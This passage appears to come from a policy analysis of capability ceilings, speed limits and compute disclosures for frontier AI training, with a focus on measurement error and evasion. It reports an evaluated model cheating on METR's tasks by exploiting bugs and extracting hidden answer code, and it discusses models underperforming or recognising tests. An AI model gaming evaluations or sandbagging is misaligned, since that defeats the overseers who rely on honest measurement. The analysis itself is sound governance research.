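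*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal, which is only a few sentences long, in full. Developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross the first limit until their "ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve and become more aware of being tested. After the first milestone, developers would set a second limit, and so on.

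Writing x for capability, C₁ for the first limit and C₂ for the second, this rule is

x(t) ≤ C₁ until developers reach milestone 1, then x(t) ≤ C₂ until they reach milestone 2

Better models have lower log-perplexity, so a ceiling on x is in practice a lower limit on log-perplexity. A capability ceiling ends when developers meet a condition, which might happen in a month or never, whereas each ceiling on the fixed path of a speed limit ends on a set date.

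PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. If 0.68 to 0.70 is the range that calls for caution, 0.70 would be a natural first limit. That would leave little room, because the gap between 0.76 and 0.70 is smaller than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may already have used up some of it. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and compute. Pachocki thinks AI-driven research could produce an "avalanche" of further advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

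OpenAI employees told critics that the company was not yet making a specific proposal. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple version in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They think it would be good if a reasonable third party judged compliance, though not as good as other ways to slow down. Pachocki does not say who the third party would be.

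Perplexity can be manipulated and is hard to compare between companies. It also doesn't measure gains from post-training, which leaves a loophole in the new ceiling too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's curve shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training. A perplexity ceiling at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of that progress. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap.

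### Limits relative to people

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, gave the idea a broader justification in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which contains two principles for standards that all developers would share. The second is close to Pachocki's: developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models, and they consider perplexity, alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for the thresholds.

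Their first principle goes further and calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Aguirre reached a similar conclusion, although he wants to keep developers from building superintelligence and OpenAI intends to build it. If alignment is not enough, a good safety record cannot by itself justify unlimited capability, and somebody has to decide how much more capable than people AI may become.

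If h(t) is human capability on the same scale as x(t), the first principle amounts to

x(t) − h(t) ≤ G

where G is the largest gap that society accepts. The ceiling on AI can then rise in two ways. People may become more capable themselves, perhaps with the help of AI tools, or they may grow more confident in safety techniques and accept a larger gap. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman expects monitoring and alignment to hold back progress first. Only later would society have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

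Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, and the hardest detail may be choosing the scale. AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so any single measure of the gap between them depends on how one weighs the tasks. Perplexity can rank models trained by the same company, but OpenAI has not explained which score would correspond to a given lead over humans.

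The post also gives a commercial reason for common limits. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. A shared ceiling would reduce that disadvantage for cautious companies.

Altman's limits could rise, and even Aguirre's agency could lift its cap if developers found a way to guarantee safety. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead write a permanent ceiling into US law.

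### Capability thresholds in law

Amodei published the sequel to *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the same day as Altman and Brockman's post. The fourth of his five principles is the 60-to-90-day wait described earlier, and the fifth concerns ceilings. As Diario TI summarises it, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. A developer could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless its safety had improved to match. He gives no values for the thresholds, which a qualified agency would set. He suggests the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as a candidate.

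His second principle would also let regulators stop a model if tests or audits showed that it posed an unacceptable risk to society. Judging by the account in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the fifth principle differs by attaching a standard of safety and security to each level of capability. A company would know in advance what it had to achieve before its models reached the next level. Under the second principle alone, it might find out only when an agency tested the finished model.

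Each of Amodei's thresholds is a ceiling for any developer that has not yet met the standard. None is meant to be final, and Amodei says that Anthropic would stop altogether only if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He therefore has no equivalent of OpenAI's first principle, under which even a well-aligned system could be too capable. OpenAI's common limits would begin as commitments among developers, while Amodei wants an agency with the legal power to block training.

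That power raises a practical problem, because an agency would have to judge a model's capability before the model existed. Pretraining loss could help forecast capability, but it doesn't account for skills a model acquires after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's reply to Pachocki. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. Kaplan proposes also tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

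## Which design copes better with measurement error?

Regulators can act only on measured levels of AI, and every measure proposed so far has some error. The kind of error matters as much as its size. A measurement that is always too low by the same factor weakens a ceiling for as long as the ceiling lasts, but does not affect the measured growth rate used to enforce a speed limit. Random errors do more harm to a speed limit, especially one that compares levels over short periods.

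### What each error does to each rule

Let m(t) be the level that the regulator measures at time t, on the same logarithmic scale as the true level x(t):

m(t) = x(t) + b + e(t)

The bias b is the same in every measurement. The noise e(t) varies randomly from one measurement to the next, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Because the scale is logarithmic, each error multiplies the measurement by some factor. A regulator who always misses half the compute has a bias of −0.3 orders of magnitude (OOM). If σ is 0.3 OOM, a measurement is typically off by a factor of two in either direction.

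Under a ceiling, a developer that goes as far as it can trains a model whose measured level is exactly C. The model's true level is then

x = C − b − e

The bias shifts the effective ceiling by its full size. If the regulator misses half the compute, every developer can use twice as much as the law intended. The noise enters only once, so its typical effect is σ. But developers keep the models they have trained, so one underestimate is enough to let the frontier past the ceiling. If the regulator measures ten models independently over the years, the largest underestimate will average about 1.5σ, or 0.46 OOM when σ is 0.3.

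A speed limit depends on the difference between two measurements. The bias appears in both, so it cancels:

measured growth = true growth + [e(t + Δ) − e(t)] / Δ

The two errors are independent, so they do not cancel, and their variances add up to 2σ². The typical error in the yearly growth rate is therefore √2·σ/Δ, where Δ is the number of years between the measurements, so halving Δ doubles the error.

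| Time between measurements | Typical error in yearly growth (σ = 0.3 OOM) | Error as a multiple of a 0.2 OOM limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.1 OOM | 25 |
| 3 months | 1.7 OOM | 8.5 |
| 1 year | 0.42 OOM | 2.1 |
| 2 years | 0.21 OOM | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 0.08 OOM | 0.4 |

With yearly comparisons and a limit of 0.2 OOM, a developer that made no progress would appear to break the rule about one time in three. A developer whose true growth was 0.7 OOM, the current pace for training compute, would appear to comply about one time in eight. Comparing levels five years apart would prevent most of these errors but would also let a developer use five years of allowance, a full order of magnitude, in a single jump.

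A third kind of error is a bias that drifts, changing by d OOM every year. It shifts both rules by the same amount. A ceiling meant to stay flat actually moves by −d a year, and a speed limit of r actually permits growth of r − d. Training compute has this error when used as a proxy for effective compute. On Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold software progress a year, d is −1. Central banks that targeted the money supply ran into a similar drift.

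### How errors add up over ten years

Noise in a single year's growth figure is only part of the problem for a speed limit. Errors may also accumulate over successive years, depending on how the regulator chooses each year's starting point.

Suppose first that the regulator measures the largest model at the end of each year and uses the same reading as the base for the next year. A developer that always uses its full allowance makes these true gains:

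year 1: r − (e₁ − e₀)

year 2: r − (e₂ − e₁)

year 3: r − (e₃ − e₂)

When the gains are added together, e₁ from the first year cancels with e₁ from the second, and so on. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T years, only the errors at the two ends remain:

total gain = rT − (e_T − e₀)

The typical error is √2·σ, or 0.42 OOM, no matter how many years have passed. If the regulator underestimates the level in one year and so lets a developer go too far, the same underestimate lowers the next year's limit, which removes the excess.

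Now suppose that the regulator measures last year's model again each January, and that this reading has its own error f. The gain in year k is r − (e_k − f_k), and the errors no longer cancel from one year to the next. Over ten years, twenty independent errors add up to a typical total of σ√20, or 1.34 OOM, which is a factor of 22 above or below the planned hundredfold rise.

The fresh readings also push the level upwards on average. In some years the errors would require a developer to shrink its largest model, and it would keep the old one instead. In other years the errors allow extra growth, and the developer takes it. With σ at 0.3 and a limit of 0.2, the average yearly gain is about 0.29 OOM, so the level would rise by about 2.9 OOM over ten years instead of 2.

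On a fixed path, the regulator compares each year's reading with a level written down in advance, so only the latest error counts and the total error stays at σ. If a reading is lenient by 0.3 OOM, the developer that benefits has to wait a year and a half for a path rising 0.2 OOM a year to catch up. However, a path written in absolute numbers is a series of ceilings, so it is subject to the full bias of the measure. The regulator can remove the bias by measuring the starting level with the same instrument, but the error in that first reading then stays in the path permanently and raises the total error to √2·σ.

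| Rule | Effect of a constant bias | Typical noise after ten years (σ = 0.3 OOM) | Effect of a drift of d a year after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | In full | 0.30 OOM for any one model | 10d |
| Fixed path, levels written in advance | In full | 0.30 OOM | 10d |
| Fixed path, start measured with the same instrument | None | 0.42 OOM | 10d |
| Rolling base, each reading reused | None | 0.42 OOM | 10d |
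| Rolling base, measured afresh every year | None | 1.34 OOM | 10d |

A regulator may have good reason to measure the old model again, for example when it replaces a test that developers have outgrown. Running last year's model and this year's on the new test removes any difference between the tests but adds fresh noise. Repeated measurement reduces that noise, since the average of four independent readings has half the random error of one, but it does not reduce a bias that is the same every time.

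### How well can anyone measure compute?

Training compute comes closest to an exact measure. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard method existed for counting it, but they thought the details mattered little while compute was growing about fourfold a year. Including fine-tuning, for instance, usually added about 1 percent to the compute used in pretraining. In the largest case they knew of for a language model, it added about 14 percent, or less than 0.06 orders of magnitude.

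The effect on capability was much larger. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, or 0.7 to 1.3 OOM. A regulator could therefore count every operation correctly and still underestimate a model's effective training compute by a factor of 20. This would not affect a speed limit if the gains were the same for every model, because the bias would be constant. But the gains have probably grown, and so become a drift, because developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning since 2024.

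Effective compute is supposed to correct for this, but the correction depends on an estimate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates vary widely. One is about threefold a year, another is about sixfold with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50, and a third is 16- to 60-fold. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because the amount of progress depends on which tasks count and how capable the compared models are. The last column of the table shows the share of this year's training compute that a regulator would allow next year to hold the growth of effective compute to 0.2 OOM.

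| Estimated algorithmic progress a year | In OOM a year | Training compute allowed next year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.48 | 53% |
| 6-fold (1 to 50) | 0.78 (0 to 1.7) | 26% (3% to 158%) |
| 10-fold (2 to 50), Epoch AI | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) | 16% (3% to 79%) |
| 16- to 60-fold | 1.2 to 1.8 | 3% to 10% |

A regulator who believed the lowest estimate would let developers use about half as much compute next year as this year, and one who believed the highest would let them use about a fortieth as much. If the regulator assumes threefold annual progress and the truth is tenfold, effective compute grows by 0.72 OOM a year instead of the intended 0.2, and by more than 7 OOM in ten years instead of 2. A ceiling on effective compute would fail by the same margin. The regulator would cut permitted training compute by two-thirds every year, trying to hold capability constant, while effective compute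 more than tripled annually.

The estimates differ from one another by several times the limit. Under a rule on effective compute, drift in the conversion from operations to capability would probably matter far more than miscounting the operations.

### How well can anyone measure capability?

Tests of finished models avoid the conversion problem, because a test score includes gains from every source. METR, which evaluates frontier models for dangerous capabilities, has made the best-known attempt to put such scores on a scale that can keep rising. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task that a model should complete successfully half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

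To find a model's horizon, METR runs it several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of one half.

The estimates are uncertain even when nothing goes wrong. In January, METR (2026) published a note by one of the method's main authors, who thought many people overstated its precision. The test suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) had measured how long humans took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times on an older and smaller suite.

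In a March analysis of its own methods, METR (2026) reports that confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. If these are 95 percent intervals around a normal error on the log scale, σ is about 0.15 OOM, half the value used in the examples above. Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR introduced the measure, or roughly 1 OOM a year. Two measurements a year apart give a growth rate with a typical error of about 0.21 OOM, which is small enough to easily distinguish that pace from a standstill but too large to show whether a developer was keeping to a limit of 0.2 OOM. Part of the error comes from the choice of tasks, which all models share, so some of it would cancel in a comparison between models.

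METR's March analysis also describes a mistake that METR had just corrected in its fitting method. A penalty had made the curves too shallow, which raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Fixing it cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, or 0.1 OOM, and changed those of earlier models less. Because the error grew with capability, it was a drifting bias that exaggerated the growth from older models to newer ones.

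Other reasonable choices also change the results. The analysis's main example was Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut its horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public tasks in AI research. Anthropic said it had not trained on them. Changing the shape of the curve could reduce recent models' horizons by up to 35 percent. Noise in the estimated length of the tasks might account for another 30 percent, though METR could not rule out anything from zero to 60 percent.

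The same analysis also shows that a model's measured horizon can fall when its performance improves, which would trouble a regulator more than the percentages. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length. A 10-hour ceiling would therefore have banned the original model but allowed the more reliable version.

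Measurement errors get much larger as models approach the longest tasks in the suite. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable and gave the model's horizon only as "at least 16 hours". A regulator could use this to show that the model had passed a 10-hour ceiling, but could not calculate how fast the frontier had moved, because a growth rate requires a figure for both the start and the end of the period.

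The June measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even worse. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested in the same setup. Sol exploited bugs or used forbidden methods to improve its results, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, but METR (2026) also reported results under other scoring rules.

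| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of 1.4 OOM, or about 16 months of progress at roughly 1 OOM a year. Repeated testing would not resolve this difference, because it comes from a scoring decision. Discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

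METR nonetheless judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using the trend is sensible when judging whether a model is dangerous, but it would be circular under a speed limit, because the regulator would be using the trend to decide whether a model had broken it.

Both rules would suffer from a scoring dispute like this one. Under a ceiling of 50 hours, Sol would be legal on one reading and illegal on the other two. Under a speed limit with a rolling base, a generous reading of Sol would raise this year's measured growth rate and lower next year's. Keeping to one scoring rule would cancel some of the bias, but only if later models cheated about as often as Sol.

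### Why perplexity is hard to compare

A perplexity score has less random noise than a time horizon because it averages over many predictions. Its weaknesses are mostly biases. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that the score measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks, although he finds it remarkable how well the two still correlate. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers similarly cautioned that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable.

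One reason is the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens before a model reads it. Companies use different tokenisers, and a company may change its own. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives the example of GPT-3, which had about 50,000 distinct tokens, and GPT-4, which had about 100,000.

David Manheim, who posts on LessWrong as Davidmanheim, objected to OpenAI's proposal because companies use different tokenisers. Anthropic's tokeniser produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict and the average loss per token is lower. A naive comparison of losses would therefore make Anthropic's models seem much closer to any common limit than they are.

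Even a small difference between tokenisers can matter. If a model's total loss on a passage is S and its tokeniser splits the passage into N tokens, its log-perplexity is S/N. Suppose two models predict the passage equally well, so S is the same, but the second model's tokeniser produces 9 percent more tokens. If the first model's log-perplexity is 0.76, the second's is 0.70. That is the gap between a model OpenAI already has and the range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities.

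Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of this difference. Several OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment was not hard, and Manheim accepted that the wording allowed one. But he also objected on grounds of fairness, arguing that a company that wants a common rule in good faith should not leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

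Different test texts cause a problem that is harder to correct. OpenAI scores its models on its own code, which other developers can't see and which is probably less like the data a competitor's model was trained on. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki admitted a score on code is a poor measure of the general ability of early models like GPT-2 and GPT-3. If every company used its own test, their scales might differ as well as their starting points. A drop of 0.05 on one company's code could be a larger advance than a drop of 0.05 on another's mixture of prose and code. Comparing each company only with its own past would correct for different starting points but not for different scales.

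Pachocki, who proposed perplexity as a way to compare developers, listed these difficulties himself. According to Mint, he believes companies could find comparable measures if they agreed to be open, but he also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about.

His most serious caveat for a regulator is that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. Most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from outside pretraining, so in the error model the score understated capability by more each year. A ceiling and a speed limit would both have missed this progress.

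Pachocki's remaining caveat is that the lowest possible loss, H, is unknown. Nobody can reduce the loss below H, because some text is inherently random and can't be predicted perfectly. The important measure may be how much of the avoidable loss, L − H, a developer has eliminated. The table shows a fall in log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.70 under three assumed values of H.

| Assumed floor | Avoidable loss before | Avoidable loss after | Share eliminated |
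|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 13% |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 38% |
| 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 55% |

Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. A speed limit of, say, 0.03 a year would therefore loosen over time even if developers obeyed it exactly. A ceiling at a particular score would not loosen in this way, but regulators would not know how much capability models would gain in the last few hundredths before reaching it.

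OpenAI's published curve may also have the wrong shape. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data. He also mentions a concern that the company did not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens and a higher loss per token. An uncorrected change could have hidden some progress in the flat stretch after GPT-4, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokeniser changed again.

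Mowshowitz wants all companies to publish their scores even if nobody can yet compare them across companies, because the change from one model to the next within a family is the most useful part. This supports using perplexity to measure speed. An unknown offset between companies' scores makes a common ceiling unfair or useless, but it cancels out when each company's new model is compared only with its old one.

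### Which errors favour which design

A speed limit works better when a measure is precise but nobody knows what its absolute level means. Perplexity is like this within one company, as long as the test and the tokeniser stay the same and post-training gains do not grow too fast. A ceiling would need agreement on which score is dangerous, and Pachocki himself does not know what capabilities will appear at 0.70. Any error in that judgement adds to the error in the measurement. A speed limit does not need this judgement, but it does not ensure that developers will stop before the dangerous level.

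A ceiling or a fixed path copes better with measurement error than a rolling base, and the difference is large for a cautious regulator. To be 95 percent sure that a given model is really below a ceiling, the regulator has to set the measured limit 1.64σ lower. With σ at 0.3 OOM, that means allowing about a third of the intended compute. For a fixed path of 0.2 OOM a year, the same margin delays every permitted level by about two and a half years, but the delay does not grow. With a rolling base and yearly comparisons, the margin is 0.7 OOM, more than three times the yearly allowance. The regulator would have to forbid all growth unless it waited more than about three and a half years between comparisons.

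Neither design copes better with drift, and the largest real errors are of this kind. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ by more than 1 OOM a year, perplexity misses gains from reasoning, and the rate at which models cheat can change from one release to the next. The best protection is to correct the measure often and make each rule short, so that drift has little time to build up. If a measure drifts by 0.5 OOM a year, a one-year ceiling is wrong by 0.5 OOM when it expires, while a ten-year ceiling or speed limit is wrong by 5 OOM.

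If companies measure honestly, the best compromise is a fixed path that starts from each company's own measured level. Constant biases cancel, and noise stays at √2·σ however long the rule lasts. Unlike a shared ceiling, this design doesn't hold companies to a common standard, so two companies could follow their paths perfectly and end up at very different levels. If companies can distort their scores on purpose, they gain the most by inflating the starting one.

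## Which design is easier to enforce, and how could developers get round it?

To enforce a ceiling on training runs, an inspector compares the size of each run with the legal maximum, regardless of the developer's earlier runs. A speed limit also needs a starting level that both sides trust, a record of the levels since then, and a rule for who inherits that record when companies merge or split. A waiting period needs no measure of size or skill, but the inspector has to know when each model finished training and which model the researchers have used since.

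| Rule | What the inspector must establish | Where disputes are likely |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training compute | Compute of each new run | What counts as part of a run |
| Speed limit on a fixed path | Compute of each new run; starting level | The starting level |
| Speed limit on a rolling base | Compute of each new run; level a year earlier; who inherits that level | Each year's level; company ownership |
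| Waiting period | Finishing date of each model; which model did each piece of research | What counts as finished, and as research |
| Cap on research's share of compute | Purpose of every computing job; total compute | What counts as research |

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly all such rules also require auditors to confirm that the compute they can see is doing what the company claims, and that the company has no compute they can't see. Otherwise a developer could keep its declared chips within the rules and do the forbidden work elsewhere. Enforcing a ceiling takes only a single comparison, but somebody still has to count the chips first.

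The waiting period may be the most intrusive rule to enforce, because somebody has to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it was AI research. Lifland says auditors would have to check every internal job for restricted models and tell internal work apart from customers' work. They would also have to check that the new model wasn't doing research under a customer's account, and that the company wasn't using a competitor's newer model instead. The AI Futures Project thinks enforcement is feasible after some trial and error, but would drop exemptions for testing and safety work if they proved too easy to abuse.

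The finishing date is also open to argument, because developers often keep training a model after its first version works. If the waiting period starts when pretraining ends, a company can keep improving the model throughout it. If every later update restarts the waiting period, a routine fix could keep researchers from using the model for another 60 days.

### Ways round a speed limit

A developer has the most to gain from cheating before a speed limit begins. Suppose it inflates its starting level by b orders of magnitude (OOM). On a fixed path, every later limit rises by the same amount:

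x(t) ≤ x(0) + b + rt

This puts the developer b/r years ahead of where it should be. At 0.2 OOM a year, doubling the starting level (b = 0.3) gains it a year and a half. The gain persists on a rolling base, because each year's allowance is added to the level before it. The developer could do this without lying. A hurried, wasteful training run just before the start date would raise its compute baseline, whether or not the model was any good. Under a rule on measured capability, it could submit its highest test results at the start and lower ones later.

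The best protection is to choose a starting date in the past, as the 0.2 OOM proposal did, and rely on records that nobody had a reason to falsify.

A rolling base also creates an incentive related to what economists call the ratchet effect. In the Soviet Union, a factory that beat its production target usually received a higher one the next year, so managers avoided doing too well. A speed limit on a rolling base likewise sets next year's limit from this year's result. But because it is a limit rather than a target, developers have the opposite incentive, to use the whole allowance before they lose it.

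Suppose the limit is 0.2 OOM a year and a developer, worried about a safety problem, grows by only 0.05 OOM one year. In every later year, its limit will be 0.15 OOM below that of a rival that used its full allowance, or about 30 percent less compute, so the rule penalises caution. A fixed path avoids this penalty, although it lets the developer catch up in one large jump. Larsen and Dean's proposed 15 percent cap on research compute also avoids it, because a company's use in one period does not affect its share in the next.

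Developers could also get round a limit set for each company by splitting up or buying other firms. If a developer at 10^27 FLOP splits in two and both halves keep a copy of its best model, both can claim to start from 10^27. A company that is far behind could buy a small firm that once trained a very large model and claim that firm's level as its own, so high baselines would become something to sell. Splitting helps even more under a cap on each company's total research compute, such as Calero's, because two companies get two caps and can share what they learn. Even a flat cap has this weakness if it is counted by company, whereas a ceiling on single training runs applies no matter which company trains the model.

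US chip export controls already take ownership into account. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs them, issued a rule requiring suppliers to get a licence before shipping chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. According to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, the rule covers firms whose ultimate parent is Chinese and intermediaries that knowingly serve them. A similar test would stop a developer from getting round a limit by splitting into subsidiaries, but not by working closely with a separately owned company.

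A company could get round the same rule by relabelling its work. The rule requires no licence for compute used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which video or product to show someone next. ChinaTalk notes that one data-centre operator in Malaysia gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance, which also develops AI models. Nobody has shown that ByteDance misuses the exemption, which BIS has only just created. But to detect misuse, BIS would have to find out what the chips are doing. An auditor would have to do the same if a developer labelled its research as customer service.

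### Ways round both designs

A developer can shift its effort to whatever the rule doesn't count, so the effect of a rule on training compute depends on which compute it includes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that most estimates of training compute cover only the final pretraining run. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, but only before people start using the model. A developer could still improve results afterwards by letting the model work longer on each problem.

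California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new one only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This could have led to disputes over whether two rounds of 2 × 10^25 FLOP should be added together.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer benefit from another company's spending. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute that a developer spends on a project, since a narrow count could leave out essential work. Even that count would omit the compute another company used to train the stronger model. The gain could be large. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow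 so closely, though they also follow by copying proven methods and using smuggled chips. A rule on training compute would miss most of the gain from distillation, but a rule on measured capability would catch it.

A developer could get round either design by understating its models' capability in tests, but this is harder to sustain under a speed limit. A constant understatement weakens a ceiling for as long as the rule lasts, but it cancels out under a speed limit, which restricts only growth. To grow by 0.5 OOM a year while reporting 0.2, a developer would have to widen the understatement by 0.3 OOM every year. After five years, its models would have to appear about 30 times weaker than they were, which is much harder to hide than a single modest understatement.

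The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect such underperformance. They could train the model on AI research tasks to see what it can do, and use AI to search the company's work for signs that it trained the model to fail. But a model might also behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the safety document for two new OpenAI models, reports the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. This does not show that the model hid its abilities, but if each generation hid more than the last, tests would increasingly understate what models can do and a speed limit would miss part of the growth.

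### Staying just below the line

A ceiling gives developers a reason to build just below it. Chip export controls are a clear example. In October 2022 the US restricted exports to China of chips above certain levels of processing power and data-transfer speed. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the processing power of its A100 but a transfer speed of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. When the US rewrote the thresholds a year later, Nvidia designed the H20 to fit below them.

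Chinese companies also found that they could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. According to the law firm Sheppard's *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026), the 2023 rule banned exports to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but left unclear whether this covered renting out the chips' computing time. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips. BIS now says the ban covered rentals all along, but it took three years to say so in a rule. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it can use for the most advanced training.

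A hard ceiling would give developers a much stronger motive to stay just under the limit than the compute thresholds in AI law do, because crossing a threshold brings duties and not a ban. Anthropic has said that most of this year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP each, the figure California's SB 53 uses to define frontier models. Better methods are a simpler explanation for this than an effort to stay under the threshold, since many of the models took far less.

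Clustering just below a ceiling is legal and does little harm if the ceiling is in the right place and covers everything that matters. Nvidia's A800 was a problem because the threshold was based on a feature that Nvidia could reduce while keeping most of what its customers wanted. A developer could similarly stay just below a ceiling on pretraining compute and make its model more capable by putting more effort into post-training.

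### Publishing where the compute goes

Larsen and Dean's plan to cap capabilities research depends on what the AI Futures Project calls Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, or VCAD. A company would log every computing job and how many GPU-hours it used (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work). For a research job, the log would also identify its owner, code and data, and any jobs or AI agents it started. For customer traffic, it would record the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trained on it. The company would then convert its different chips to a common unit, estimate how much hardware stood idle and sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, using both AI and human reviewers.

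The company would publish the share of compute in each category, perhaps every two weeks. It would also publish its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the independent auditor could not resolve. Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosures into the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and then move them somewhere with stronger penalties for lying, such as the company's financial reports.

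Each disclosure would also describe about 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capabilities work. The company would choose them at random, in proportion to their compute. If a fraction f of that compute is mislabelled, the chance that at least one mislabelled project appears among n independent picks is

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Mislabelled share | Chance one appears in a single disclosure (30 picks) | Chance one appears within a year (780 picks) |
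|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 79% | Practically certain |
| 10% | 96% | Practically certain |

Even a small amount of mislabelled work would therefore almost certainly turn up within a year, but it is unclear whether anyone would recognise it from a short description.

Larsen and Dean admit that their basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies try hard to cheat. Executives might lie, or employees might conspire without the executives knowing. The two attacks that worry Larsen and Dean most, using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities work, do not require deliberate deception. Some customers also have agreements under which the company does not keep their text, so the log would not contain their transcripts for an auditor to read.

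They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under pressure. If this means 6 percent of all compute, a company under a 15 percent cap could be using 21 percent for capabilities, two-fifths more than the rule allows.

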